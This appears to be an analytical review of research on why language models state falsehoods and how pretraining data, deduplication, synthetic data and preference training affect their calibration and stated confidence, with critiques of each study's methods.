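Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is near zero, so the bound gives no reason to expect errors on them. A birthday that appears only in one obituary is a singleton, as are many details in town meeting notes. Collecting more text may not help much. Kalai and Vempala note that in power-law data, where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear once often stays constant as the dataset grows.

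The monofact rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, doesn't explain every hallucination. Books and articles usually appear in several places, such as publication indexes and authors' web pages, so their monofact rate should be low. Yet language models have been notorious for making up references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model has to store a huge number of facts. Other errors come from a poor fit between model and task. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Repeating facts more often in the training data probably wouldn't fix this, but a reasoning model answered correctly by spelling out the word.

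The 2024 bound also assumes that each document states at most one fact, that documents are independent draws from an unchanging source, and that no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. Real text violates all of these assumptions. For example, a model that learns that someone eats the same lunch every day will make fewer false statements about that person's lunches. False statements in the training data would tend to raise the error rate. I would therefore use the bound to explain why models make false statements about rare facts, not to calculate a particular model's error rate.

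### Experiments that vary how often facts appear

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how many copies of each fact went into the training data. They drew the number of copies from a Pareto distribution, which has the density

$$f(x) = \frac{\gamma}{x^{\gamma + 1}} \quad \text{for } x \ge 1$$

A small $\gamma$ gives a long tail, so some facts get many copies. The probability that a fact gets two or more copies is $2^{-\gamma}$, which is a half for $\gamma = 1$ and an eighth for $\gamma = 3$. Raising $\gamma$ therefore leaves more facts with a single copy, which raises the monofact rate.

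The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The models trained on IMDb film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can easily join the start of one record to the end of another. Each model trained on 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 more. As the monofact rate went from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows a false-statement rate well below the monofact rate only if miscalibration is high, and miscalibration did rise with the monofact rate.

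The next experiment deliberately raised miscalibration while holding the monofact rate fixed, by counting some training records twice. Doubling 312 of 5,000 records, about 6%, halved the share of false records the model generated in some cases. The effect was strongest when the monofact rate was high. Doubling every record changed nothing, because the model's probabilities depend only on relative counts.

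Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four neural language models on invented biographies. They generated 10,000 distinct biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer, and sampled from them to get monofact rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. They measured how often the models wrote false biographies when generating freely and how often they failed to complete prompts such as a name followed by "'s birthday is". Lower monofact rates led to faster learning and fewer errors on both measures.

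In the main test of repetition, T5-Small trained normally for the first two-thirds of the run on data with a monofact rate of 27.65%. For the rest of the run, a randomly chosen 5% of the examples appeared ten times each. False statements fell by about 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high. Errors on the prompts dipped and then leveled off, whereas they kept falling slowly without the repetition, so late repetition prevented some further learning.

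The timing mattered, and its effect depended on the type of model:

| Model | Repetition late in training | Repetition early in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | about 40% fewer false statements | little or no effect | little or no effect |
| T5-Large | fewer false statements | little or no effect | little or no effect |
| GPT-2 Medium and Large | more false statements | 8 to 10% fewer | little or no effect |

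T5 has one component that reads the input and another that writes the output. GPT-2 has a single component that does both, as do most current chat models, so the GPT-2 results are more relevant. They show a much smaller benefit and contradict the paper's general advice to repeat examples at the end of training. Miao and Kearns suggest that the results differ because the two designs use attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another, in different ways, but they did not test this.

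All four models have fewer than a billion parameters and date from 2019 or 2020. They were already pretrained when the experiment began, so the results show the effect of varying how often facts appear in fine-tuning data. Lower monofact rates also had a drawback, because they left the model with fewer people to learn about. In a sample of 10,000 biographies with a monofact rate of 27.65%, at most about 6,400 can be different.

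Miao and Kearns argue that repetition helps because the model puts more probability on facts it has learned well, and so draws less often from the uncertain region where rare truths and plausible falsehoods look alike. Their measurements for T5-Small fit this explanation, since its probability moved toward the high-confidence groups. They did not compare confidence with accuracy on questions, so the effect of repetition on ECE is unknown. High confidence doesn't harm ECE when the model has memorized a fact correctly, but it becomes a problem if it spreads to facts the model hasn't learned.

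### Confidence about people the model has never seen

There is some evidence that confidence spreads in this way. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet and colleagues (2025) trained 44-million-parameter models from scratch on invented biographies and tracked their knowledge during training. As soon as the models learned facts about particular people, they became overconfident about people who were not in the data. For an unfamiliar name, a calibrated model would instead use general frequencies, such as the share of people from each city.

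Ordinary pretraining may discourage overconfidence about unfamiliar people more than the experiment did. Web text keeps introducing new names, and a model that is overconfident about them incurs a higher loss. A dataset that repeats the same people provides little of this training signal. If this is right, rare facts cause false statements but also train the model to be uncertain about people who weren't in its training data. Nobody has tested this directly.

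Zucchet and colleagues also found that uneven frequencies helped models start learning individual facts sooner but led to overfitting. This complicates the case for repetition, because overfitting can make a model overconfident.

### What this means for removing duplicates

Developers usually remove duplicate documents from pretraining data, partly to prevent overfitting. Miao and Kearns argue from their results against doing this everywhere. The effect of deduplication on the monofact rate seems to support them. For example, a dataset of 10,000 statements that contains 2,000 facts once and another 2,000 four times each has a monofact rate of 20%. Keeping one copy of each fact leaves 4,000 statements and raises the rate to 100%.

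But removing the copies does not remove any facts, and a model could still learn all 4,000. The bound no longer applies because the remaining statements are not independent draws from the original source. For the same reason, a developer can't avoid the bound by copying the whole dataset, which would lower the monofact rate to 0 without adding any information. Adding or removing copies changes how many chances the model has to memorize each fact and which frequencies it learns to match.

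Deduplication is most likely to weaken a model's knowledge of obscure facts that spread by copying. Removing copies of a page still leaves a country's capital in thousands of other documents. But if 50 websites have copied an obituary word for word, only one copy may survive, and the birthday in it becomes a monofact, a fact that appears only once in the training data.

A developer could instead remove duplicates and then repeat selected examples. Miao and Kearns expect that repeating monofacts would work better than repeating examples at random, but they haven't tried it. They warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts too often, and that heavy repetition could interfere with learning general rules, such as how to add. Researchers could settle the question for calibration by pretraining the same model on data with and without duplicates and comparing its confidence with its accuracy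 on common and rare facts.

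## What filtering and mixing pretraining data does to calibration

No published study seems to have varied a language model's pretraining text and then measured, question by question, whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Fan and colleagues came closest, with nine data mixtures, but they compared average confidence with average accuracy over whole benchmarks. A more recent comparison measured calibration in models trained on two different corpora, but only for single tokens.

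Older comparisons disagree about whether more pretraining data helps. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) found a lower ECE in RoBERTa than in BERT, an earlier text model of the same design, and attributed the difference to RoBERTa's pretraining. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) found that four newer models, including RoBERTa, were better calibrated than BERT, and suggested that a larger corpus may be the reason. But RoBERTa also trained for longer and with a different masking procedure, so the corpus may not be the cause. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) isolated the effect of dataset size by pretraining image classifiers on subsets of the same collection, and found little consistent effect on calibration error.

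### The nine mixtures

Fan and colleagues combined web pages, code and reference text in proportions of 65/25/10, 45/35/20 or 25/45/30. The web pages came from RefinedWeb, which has little quality filtering; FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that look educational; or DCLM, which uses a model to score pages for quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual scoring method, in which developers train a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from a large set of ordinary ones, score every page with it, and keep the top fraction. The classifier does not check facts, so a well-written falsehood can pass.

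A design flaw affects the main comparison. The RefinedWeb mixtures used code from the StarCoder collection, while the other six used code from The Stack v2. Any difference between RefinedWeb and FineWeb-Edu could therefore come from the code rather than the web text. Only the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM mixtures differ in web text alone.

The paper also leaves unclear how long the models trained. It gives 12 billion training tokens for the 240-million-parameter models and 52 billion for the 1-billion-parameter ones, but its listed settings for both sizes are 200,000 steps of 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 210 billion tokens.

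The 20 benchmarks are multiple-choice and cover common sense, science, language inference (whether one sentence follows from another) and semantic understanding, such as spotting paraphrases. Confidence is the probability the model gives its chosen answer, averaged over a benchmark.

### How much confidence carries over to fine-tuning

Across mixtures, the correlation between a model's confidence before and after SFT averaged about 0.7 at the smaller model size and 0.4 at the larger, but it varied widely by subject. At the smaller size, it was 0.87 for commonsense, 0.82 for science and only 0.21 for language inference.

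Correlations on individual benchmarks varied much more at the larger size. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.93 to 0.88. On SIQA, which asks about social situations, it fell from 0.93 to −0.35, so the mixtures that produced more confident models before SFT tended to produce less confident ones afterwards. These figures are imprecise because they come from only nine mixtures. A correlation of 0.4 from nine points has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.36 to 0.84.

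Fan and colleagues conclude that larger models reorganize their confidence more during SFT. But according to their settings, the larger models also had twice as much SFT (12,730 steps over ten passes through the data, against 6,365 steps over five), though at half the learning rate. Longer fine-tuning could weaken the link with pretraining at any size, so the experiment does not separate the effect of model size from that of longer fine-tuning.

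### Why the alignment measure is not calibration

To judge calibration, Fan and colleagues use what they call performance-confidence alignment:

$$r_{\text{align}} = \text{corr}(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{c})$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ lists a model's accuracy on each benchmark in a category and $\mathbf{c}$ lists its average confidence on each. They treat a high value as a sign of good calibration. Two invented models, each tested on three benchmarks, show why it isn't:

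| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Alignment | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.85, 1.00 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 | 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 | −1 | 0.03 |

Model A is badly overconfident on every benchmark despite its perfect alignment. Model B's average confidence is always within 0.04 of its accuracy, even though its alignment is the worst possible. Alignment is a correlation, so it does not depend on the overall level of confidence, and adding 0.1 to every confidence figure would leave it unchanged.

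The measure also contains no information about individual questions, so the slightly negative alignment on commonsense does not support Fan and colleagues' interpretation that the models are more confident when they are wrong. A model could be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones on every benchmark and still have negative alignment, if its average confidence were higher on the harder benchmarks.

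Even the format of the questions can create a correlation. Two of the four language inference benchmarks have three answer options, and the other two have two. A model that guesses at random and assigns equal probability to each option has an accuracy and a confidence of 1/3 on the three-option benchmarks and 1/2 on the two-option ones, so its alignment is 1.

Fan and colleagues had the figures for a more useful test, which is to compare average confidence with average accuracy on a benchmark. The difference between the two is a lower bound on ECE, however the bins are drawn. A model that averages 0.85 confidence and 0.60 accuracy has an ECE of at least 0.25. Reporting this difference for all nine mixtures would have shown which data left the models overconfident on average.

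### What educational filtering changed

The paper's most striking result concerns language inference. At the smaller size, FineWeb-Edu models were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than RefinedWeb models, but alignment fell from 0.68 to −0.12. At the larger size both effects reversed. Accuracy was 4.4 points lower and alignment was 0.16 higher, although it only rose from −0.26 to −0.10. The full set of alignment figures is less orderly:

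| Web text | 240M, before SFT | 240M, after SFT | 1B, before SFT | 1B, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 0.68 | 0.43 | −0.26 | 0.66 |
| FineWeb-Edu | −0.12 | 0.31 | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| DCLM | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

After SFT, FineWeb-Edu is lower than RefinedWeb at both sizes. In the cleaner comparison with DCLM, FineWeb-Edu is lower before SFT and higher afterwards at both sizes.

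Much of this could be chance. Each correlation covers four benchmarks, one of which has only 56 questions. If accuracy and confidence were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation over four points would be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and two independent ones would differ by 0.8 or more about 36% of the time. Each figure in the table draws on three mixtures, but this may not make it much more reliable because the four benchmarks are the same each time. After SFT, the larger models also averaged only 43 to 44% on language inference, close to the roughly 42% expected from random guessing.

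The share of code has similarly erratic effects. At the larger size, alignment on language inference was −0.32 with 25% code, −0.64 with 35% and 0.26 with 45%. After SFT, the order reversed, with values of 0.19, 0.71 and 0.06. Fan and colleagues suggest that more code may improve calibration but reduce accuracy somewhat, though these numbers only weakly support that.

Science is the stable category, with alignment between 0.68 and 0.85 for every web source, before and after SFT. FineWeb-Edu raised science accuracy by 2.1 points at the smaller size and 2.5 at the larger. Fan and colleagues conclude that confidence scores are trustworthy for science questions. The alignment values show that the models were more confident on the easier science benchmarks, which is also true of Model A.

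Their warning against choosing data based on small models is better supported. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared training on filtered and unfiltered web text and found that the loss curves crossed in larger models, and crossed earlier as the models grew. The study measured loss, not calibration, but its results make it less likely that a filter's effect at one model size will hold at another.

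### Whether to choose better data or correct the model later

Alignment in each category looks much the same before and after SFT, at about 0.8 for science and near or below zero for commonsense. This is the main reason Fan and colleagues prefer data curation to post-hoc calibration. But alignment also looks much the same across all three web sources, so the result is poor evidence that choosing different data would change it.

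The mixtures differed most on language inference, but these differences did not last through SFT. Mixtures with higher alignment before SFT tended to have lower alignment afterwards, with a correlation of about −0.4 at both sizes.

The paper also recommends explicit calibration after SFT as models grow, and suggests *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw scores by a single fitted number, for commonsense and semantic tasks. The experiment didn't test any post-hoc method, so it can't show which approach works better. A fair test would be to recalibrate the models from all nine mixtures and check whether the choice of data still made a difference.

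### Two corpora compared token by token

The best evidence that pretraining data affects calibration is in an appendix to *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026). The paper tested models from DataDecide, a set of open models that share a design but differ in their pretraining data. Some were trained on C4, a collection of web pages from 2019, and others on Dolma, which mixes web pages with code, mathematics, Reddit posts and other text. The test passages came from web pages collected in August 2026.

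They left each model as it was and fitted a correction that saw only the model's predicted probabilities, not the text. Then they measured how far the correction lowered the loss on other passages. If $q$ is the model's prediction, $a(q)$ the corrected one and $c(q)$ the true frequency of each token given that prediction, then

$$L(q) - L(a(q)) = C(q) - \mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(c(q)\,\|\,a(q)) \le C(q)$$

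where $C(q)$ is the calibration error. The KL term measures how far the correction is from the ideal one and is never negative. The reduction in loss is therefore a lower bound on the calibration error.

They tried two flexible corrections. One gave each token in the vocabulary its own scale and offset, and the other was a small neural network. The reductions, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, were:

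| Parameters | C4, scale and offset | Dolma, scale and offset | C4, network | Dolma, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 0.819 | 0.317 | 0.511 | 0.306 |
| 371 million | 0.930 | 0.265 | 0.594 | 0.327 |
| 598 million | 1.029 | 0.273 | 0.588 | 0.290 |
| 1.28 billion | 1.182 | 0.208 | 0.541 | 0.270 |

The C4 models had more correctable error in all eight comparisons, but the amounts are tiny. The largest, 1.182, is about 0.16% of that model's total loss. The amounts are also lower bounds, so the differences might arise only because the correction removed a larger share of the error in some models than in others. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used one training run for each corpus and size.

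The difference between C4 and Dolma also seems to lie mostly in the less likely tokens. A simpler correction that adjusted only the top token's probability gained 0.051 for C4 and 0.031 for Dolma at the largest size. At the smallest size, it gained more for Dolma than for C4. ECE depends on confidence in the top answer, so these two corpora might produce no visible difference in ECE on ordinary questions.

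Dolma may have done better because it is broader and more like the test passages, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not test this explanation. The explanation would fit the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which predicts calibration only on text that resembles the training data.

DataDecide also includes models trained on Dolma with one kind of text removed. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) used the 1-billion-parameter versions to rate the severity of distress in online posts, and found that removing code, Reddit or instruction-style text changed the ratings they gave. The paper uses "calibration" to mean how the models use the rating scale, not how confident they are. Testing the same models on questions with known answers would provide much of the missing evidence without any new pretraining.

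### What happens when the text contains wrong answers

Filtering can also change how often a model reads a wrong answer. In theory, a model's confidence should match the share of texts that give each answer, whether or not the answer is true. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was the correct answer's share of the probability:

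$$\text{share} = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1 + \cdots + p_k}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the probabilities of all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that matches the training frequencies has a share of 50%.

When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule per problem type, the share stayed between 43.5 and 48.8% for models of 3.5 to 86 million parameters. Most of the shortfall from 50% came from the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the share reached 59.0% in the largest model but fell below 50% in smaller ones, partly because they gave probability to answers that never appeared in the data. The contrast between consistent and random errors has limits, since another false rule, which changed only the first step of a calculation, lost probability to the correct answer.

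These results come from problems the models had trained on, and Krestnikov did not measure calibration. They still suggest that removing a popular misconception would help calibration more than removing scattered mistakes, but a filter based on writing quality could easily miss the misconception.

Random errors may even cause underconfidence. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one from the training data 87.4% of the time, but the correct solution's average share of the probability was only 59.0%. The most likely answer may therefore be right much more often than its probability implies.

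### Labelling the source of each document

Developers can also label text instead of removing it, for example by putting the web address at the start of each document. In principle, a model could then learn which sources to trust. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested labels on artificial languages, where they knew exactly how each sequence was generated. Five choices, each between two sets of grammar rules, gave 32 possible grammars. Half the training sequences began with labels for one, three or all five of the choices, and the other half had blanks in their place. A comparison model saw blanks in place of labels on every sequence.

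When tested without labels, the models showed no significant difference in token-level ECE, and their loss was nearly identical. But the models trained with labels did much worse on short prompts. Given five tokens to continue, the model trained without labels produced a grammatical sequence 81% of the time, compared with 7% for the model trained with three labels and 0% for the model trained with five. Given 25 tokens, all the models scored between 82% and 88%.

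The models trained with labels had not learned to work out the grammar from a few tokens, and average ECE did not reveal the problem. The null result on calibration is therefore weak evidence that labelling is harmless. It also doesn't show whether labels can teach a model which sources to trust, because Higuchi and colleagues used no false text or unreliable sources.

### Adding text written by models

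Much new training text comes from language models. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, report that calibration worsens before accuracy does as models train on such text, so a rising expected calibration error (ECE) could serve as an early warning. They fine-tuned pretrained models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on mixtures in which up to half the examples were the models' own unchecked output, so the results don't directly concern pretraining data.

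The main example is a 6.9-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, with 30% synthetic data:

| Round of training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 23.8% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 21.3% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 18.9% | 0.28 |

Here ECE rises in the first round and accuracy doesn't clearly fall until the second. However, three other tables in the paper give an accuracy of 19.3% for the same model, task, mixture and round. If that figure is right, accuracy fell by a fifth as calibration worsened, so the rise in ECE was not an early warning. Du and colleagues write that ECE rises two to three generations before accuracy drops, but their table contradicts this.

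Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) set out to test the same idea in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. The planned test supported the hypothesis in one of three runs and was inconclusive in the other two. Accuracy never fell significantly in any run, so there was no later decline for calibration to predict.

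The model did become more confident. At the start its average confidence on 600 multiple-choice questions was 0.963 and its accuracy 0.573, so anything that lowered its confidence would have looked like an improvement. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated the starting model with temperature scaling, applied the same correction after five rounds, and measured the *drift*, which is average confidence minus accuracy:

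| Training data in each round | Runs | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| All of the model's answers, two passes | 3 | +0.049 |
| All of the model's answers, one pass | 3 | −0.017 |
| A random half of the answers | 3 | −0.003 |
| The half the model was most confident in | 1 | +0.046 |
| 25% reference answers from the question sets | 1 | −0.139 |
| 50% reference answers from the question sets | 3 | −0.190 |

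Training on a model's own text doesn't have to make it more confident. If the samples come from the model's exact distribution $p$, the expected change in each weight $w$ is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial w} = \sum_y \frac{\partial p(y)}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,1 = 0$$

The standard procedure departs from this in two ways. It trains on each answer twice, which pulls the model toward that answer. It also cuts off unlikely tokens during sampling, so whenever one token has a probability of at least 95%, the model always writes it. Over four rounds, the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60%. In a single run with one pass and no cutoff, the entropy stayed flat.

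Filtering by the model's own confidence looks risky, since it led to more drift than keeping a random half of the answers. Mixing in reference answers is the standard protection against the loss of variety that repeated self-training can cause, but here it left the model underconfident. Adjusting the temperature again, without using any correct answers, reduced ECE in the 50% mixture from 0.192 to 0.074. In this small fine-tuning experiment, changing the data moved confidence too far, and a post-hoc correction fixed most of the problem. Fan and colleagues did not compare the two.

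## Where a model's stated confidence comes from in its training data

The pretraining loss can calibrate the probabilities a model gives to its answers, but it doesn't calibrate statements like "I'm 90% sure". *ConfTuner* (2025) points out that "Confidence: 80%" is a sequence of tokens, not a numeric confidence. During pretraining, the model learns to predict those tokens as it would any other text.

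Suppose 1,000 forum posts answer a certain kind of question and then state a confidence, which is 100% in 700 posts and 50% in the other 300. A model trained on these posts minimizes its loss by writing "100%" with probability 0.7 and "50%" with probability 0.3 after such an answer. Its average stated confidence is then 85%, regardless of how often its own answers are right. If 40% of them are right, the model is overconfident by 45 percentage points, even though it states each confidence exactly as often as the posts do.

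Ordinary training text records how sure its writers were, and they knew different things from the model. The model's stated confidence can still carry some information about whether it is right, since people probably express more doubt about hard questions, and some of those will be hard for the model too. But nothing in the text corrects the model when its knowledge differs from the writer's.

### Percentages and hedges in ordinary text

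People also use the language of confidence for many purposes other than saying how sure they are. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted percentages in the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text. They found peaks at multiples of five and ten, with spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%. Some of these percentages don't express anyone's certainty, as in "100% organic" or "95% confidence interval". Of 100 uses of "100%" that they read in question and answer posts, 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty.

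They also counted phrases in posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The figures are uses per million words:

| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

The people asking for help used words that express certainty more than the people answering them. People often write "I'm sure" in a question when they are admitting they don't know something, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and they often write "I think" in an answer just to be polite.

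This may explain an odd result with GPT-3. The model answered trivia questions correctly 42% of the time when Zhou and colleagues put "I'm certain it's" before its answer, and 56% of the time when they put "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The experiment shows how a phrase affects the answer that follows, but it doesn't show how a model chooses a phrase. Nobody changed the training data to confirm the explanation.

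The mix of sources matters too. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) searched 10,000 news articles, 1,000 arXiv papers, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 books for percentages and for phrases expressing certainty or doubt. They found that 100% was exceptionally common in news, often in quotations from people expressing absolute certainty, while 50% was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in arXiv papers. About 79% of whole-number percentages never appeared in the books. How often phrases of certainty and doubt appeared also differed between sources.

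They then took 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets, which developers use for SFT. Certainty phrases outnumbered doubt phrases in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. In every dataset except Aya, the largest group was phrases that could go either way. These counts depend on a long word list that treats "will", "must" and "fact" as signs of certainty, "may" and "could" as signs of doubt, and "can" as ambiguous. "This will take ten minutes" therefore counts as certain. The results describe the general tone of the data better than they describe how often replies express confidence in an answer. (Whether anyone can score hedges reliably is a separate problem.)

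Six commercial models tended to use the phrases that were common in the four text sources. The rank correlation was between 0.33 and 0.53 for phrases and between 0.06 and 0.47 for percentages (1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated). Some agreement would occur whatever the models had trained on, because common English words are common almost everywhere.

A second experiment by Ulmer and colleagues gives better evidence that stated confidence depends on more than the question. They asked models the same 250 trivia questions but assigned them different roles, such as an employee answering a boss or a citizen answering a monarch. In strict hierarchies, the models almost always expressed a degree of confidence, often in both words and numbers, while in a neutral setting most used only one of these or neither. Calibration also varied drastically between roles.

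### Tracing a stated probability back to documents

Researchers can also start from a stated probability and look for the training documents that influenced it. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) did this with the TracVC method in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. They used the OLMo models, whose training data is public, and about 4,800 questions from five question sets.

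In one study, researchers had a model answer a question and then give the probability that its answer was correct. They then searched the pretraining and post-training data separately. From each, they retrieved the ten examples that best matched the words of the question and answer (the content set) and the ten that best matched the request for a probability and the number the model gave (the confidence set).

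To estimate the influence of a training example $d$, they compared two gradients:

$$\psi(d) = \frac{\nabla \ell(d) \cdot \nabla \ell(q, a, p, c)}{\|\nabla \ell(d)\|\;\|\nabla \ell(q, a, p, c)\|}$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer, $p$ the request for a probability and $c$ the probability the model gave. A gradient measures how a small change in the model's weights would change the loss. To save computation, TracVC uses only the weights that represent the input tokens. If the two gradients point in similar directions, $\psi$ is close to 1, and a training step on the example would also make the model's exchange about the question more likely.

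The last step compares every example in the content set with every example in the confidence set, which gives 100 pairs per question. The ratio is the number of pairs in which the content example has more influence, divided by the number in which the confidence example does:

| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Both | Both, leaving out $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
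| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

A ratio of 0.78 means the content example won about 44% of the pairs, and 1.42 means it won about 59%. Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may be imitating the language of certainty instead of basing its confidence on relevant material. They suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns. But the two OLMo2 models also differed in post-training data, so size may not be the cause.

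The last column of the table shows that leaving out the stated probability barely changes the ratios. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also raises a more serious doubt, because it suggests that the ratios are little help in explaining why a model wrote 0.9 and not 0.6. The gradient covers the whole exchange, including the question and answer, so a document can score highly without having much to do with the number.

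Different ways of summarizing the influence scores also give conflicting results. For OLMo2-13B, the most influential example came from the confidence set for more than half the questions, but average influence was higher in the content set. For OLMo-7B, the most influential example also usually came from the confidence set, yet the model's ratio is above 1.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Matching by words misses documents that make the same point in different words, and can pick up irrelevant ones that happen to contain "confidence". Gradient-based estimates are noisy, and sometimes poorly predict the effect of retraining the model without a document. The study did no retraining. It also compared the ratio with accuracy but not with calibration, so it is unclear whether the stated confidence of models with a higher ratio is better calibrated.

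The ratios generally stayed on the same side of 1 through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Xia and colleagues take this as a hint that pretraining determines which side they fall on, but the evidence is weak because all the examples in that comparison came from post-training data.

### Annotators who prefer replies without hedges

There is clearer evidence that preference training discourages expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions with RLHF expressed certainty more often.

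One possible source of a model's stated confidence is the paired replies that developers use to train a reward model. In four such datasets, doubt phrases appeared in 4.47% of the chosen replies and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so a reply with a doubt phrase was the chosen one about 47% of the time. Certainty phrases were also slightly more common in rejected replies, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The annotators seem to have preferred plain statements to those with either kind of phrase.

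Readers take a plain statement as a confident one. In a test with 25 people, about 90% relied on a plain answer, and about 90% relied on an answer introduced by a phrase like "I'm certain it's". Training that removes hedges can therefore make a model sound more certain even if it adds no expressions of certainty.

The bias against hedged replies in the data is small, and some of it may be justified. When Zhou and colleagues asked chat models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 32% of answers with doubt phrases were right, compared with 53% of answers with certainty phrases. Annotators who rejected hedged replies may therefore partly have been rejecting worse answers. Reward models can be more biased than the data. All those tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) scored direct wrong answers above hedged ones, and some also give higher scores to answers with high numerical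 confidence.

Zhou and colleagues suggest correcting the preference data and training annotators to notice the bias. They also suggest, but did not test, pretraining on more varied sources, such as podcasts, news transcripts and conversations, because the written internet contains only part of the language people use to express doubt. Adding speech would probably give a model a wider range of hedges, but, as with the forum posts, the hedges would reflect what the speakers knew.

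### A token for "I don't know"

A model's own mistakes provide a more direct signal. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added an IDK token, short for "I don't know", to the vocabulary of existing models and continued their pretraining with a modified loss. When the model's top choice is wrong, part of the training target moves from the correct next token to the IDK token:

$$\text{target} = (1 - \lambda)\,\text{correct token} + \lambda\,\text{IDK}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{max}}}\right)$$

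where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability of the correct token and $p_{\text{max}}$ that of the top choice. Suppose a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "Germany" at 0.5 and "France" at 0.2. Then λ is 0.3, and the target is 70% "France" and 30% IDK. When the top choice is right, λ is 0 and an extra penalty discourages the IDK token. The penalty and the factor of ½ are there because an early version of the loss taught models to predict IDK almost everywhere.

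The method needs no labelled questions. Cohen and colleagues used it to train Mistral-7B on a billion tokens from the Pile, then compared the result with methods that leave the model unchanged. *Precision* is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of all questions that it answers correctly. PopQA's questions are about simple facts.

| Method | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | PopQA precision | PopQA recall |
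|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0% | 52.0% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Answer only above a probability threshold | 70.4% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
| Answer only if most samples agree | 68.5% | 52.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| IDK token | 72.5% | 52.0% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

Training on the same text with the ordinary loss changed little, so the improvement came from the new objective. On TriviaQA, the model avoided many wrong answers without reducing recall. On PopQA, it answered only about a quarter of the questions and lost more than 40% of its correct answers. Sampling several answers and checking for agreement did nearly as well on TriviaQA without any training.

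These scores measure how well the model chooses when to answer, not whether it is calibrated. The loss also gives no reason to expect the IDK token's probability to match the chance of error. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. If we treat the target as fixed at each training step, the loss is lowest when the model puts 62.5% on A, 31.25% on B and 6.25% on IDK, even though A is wrong 40% of the time.

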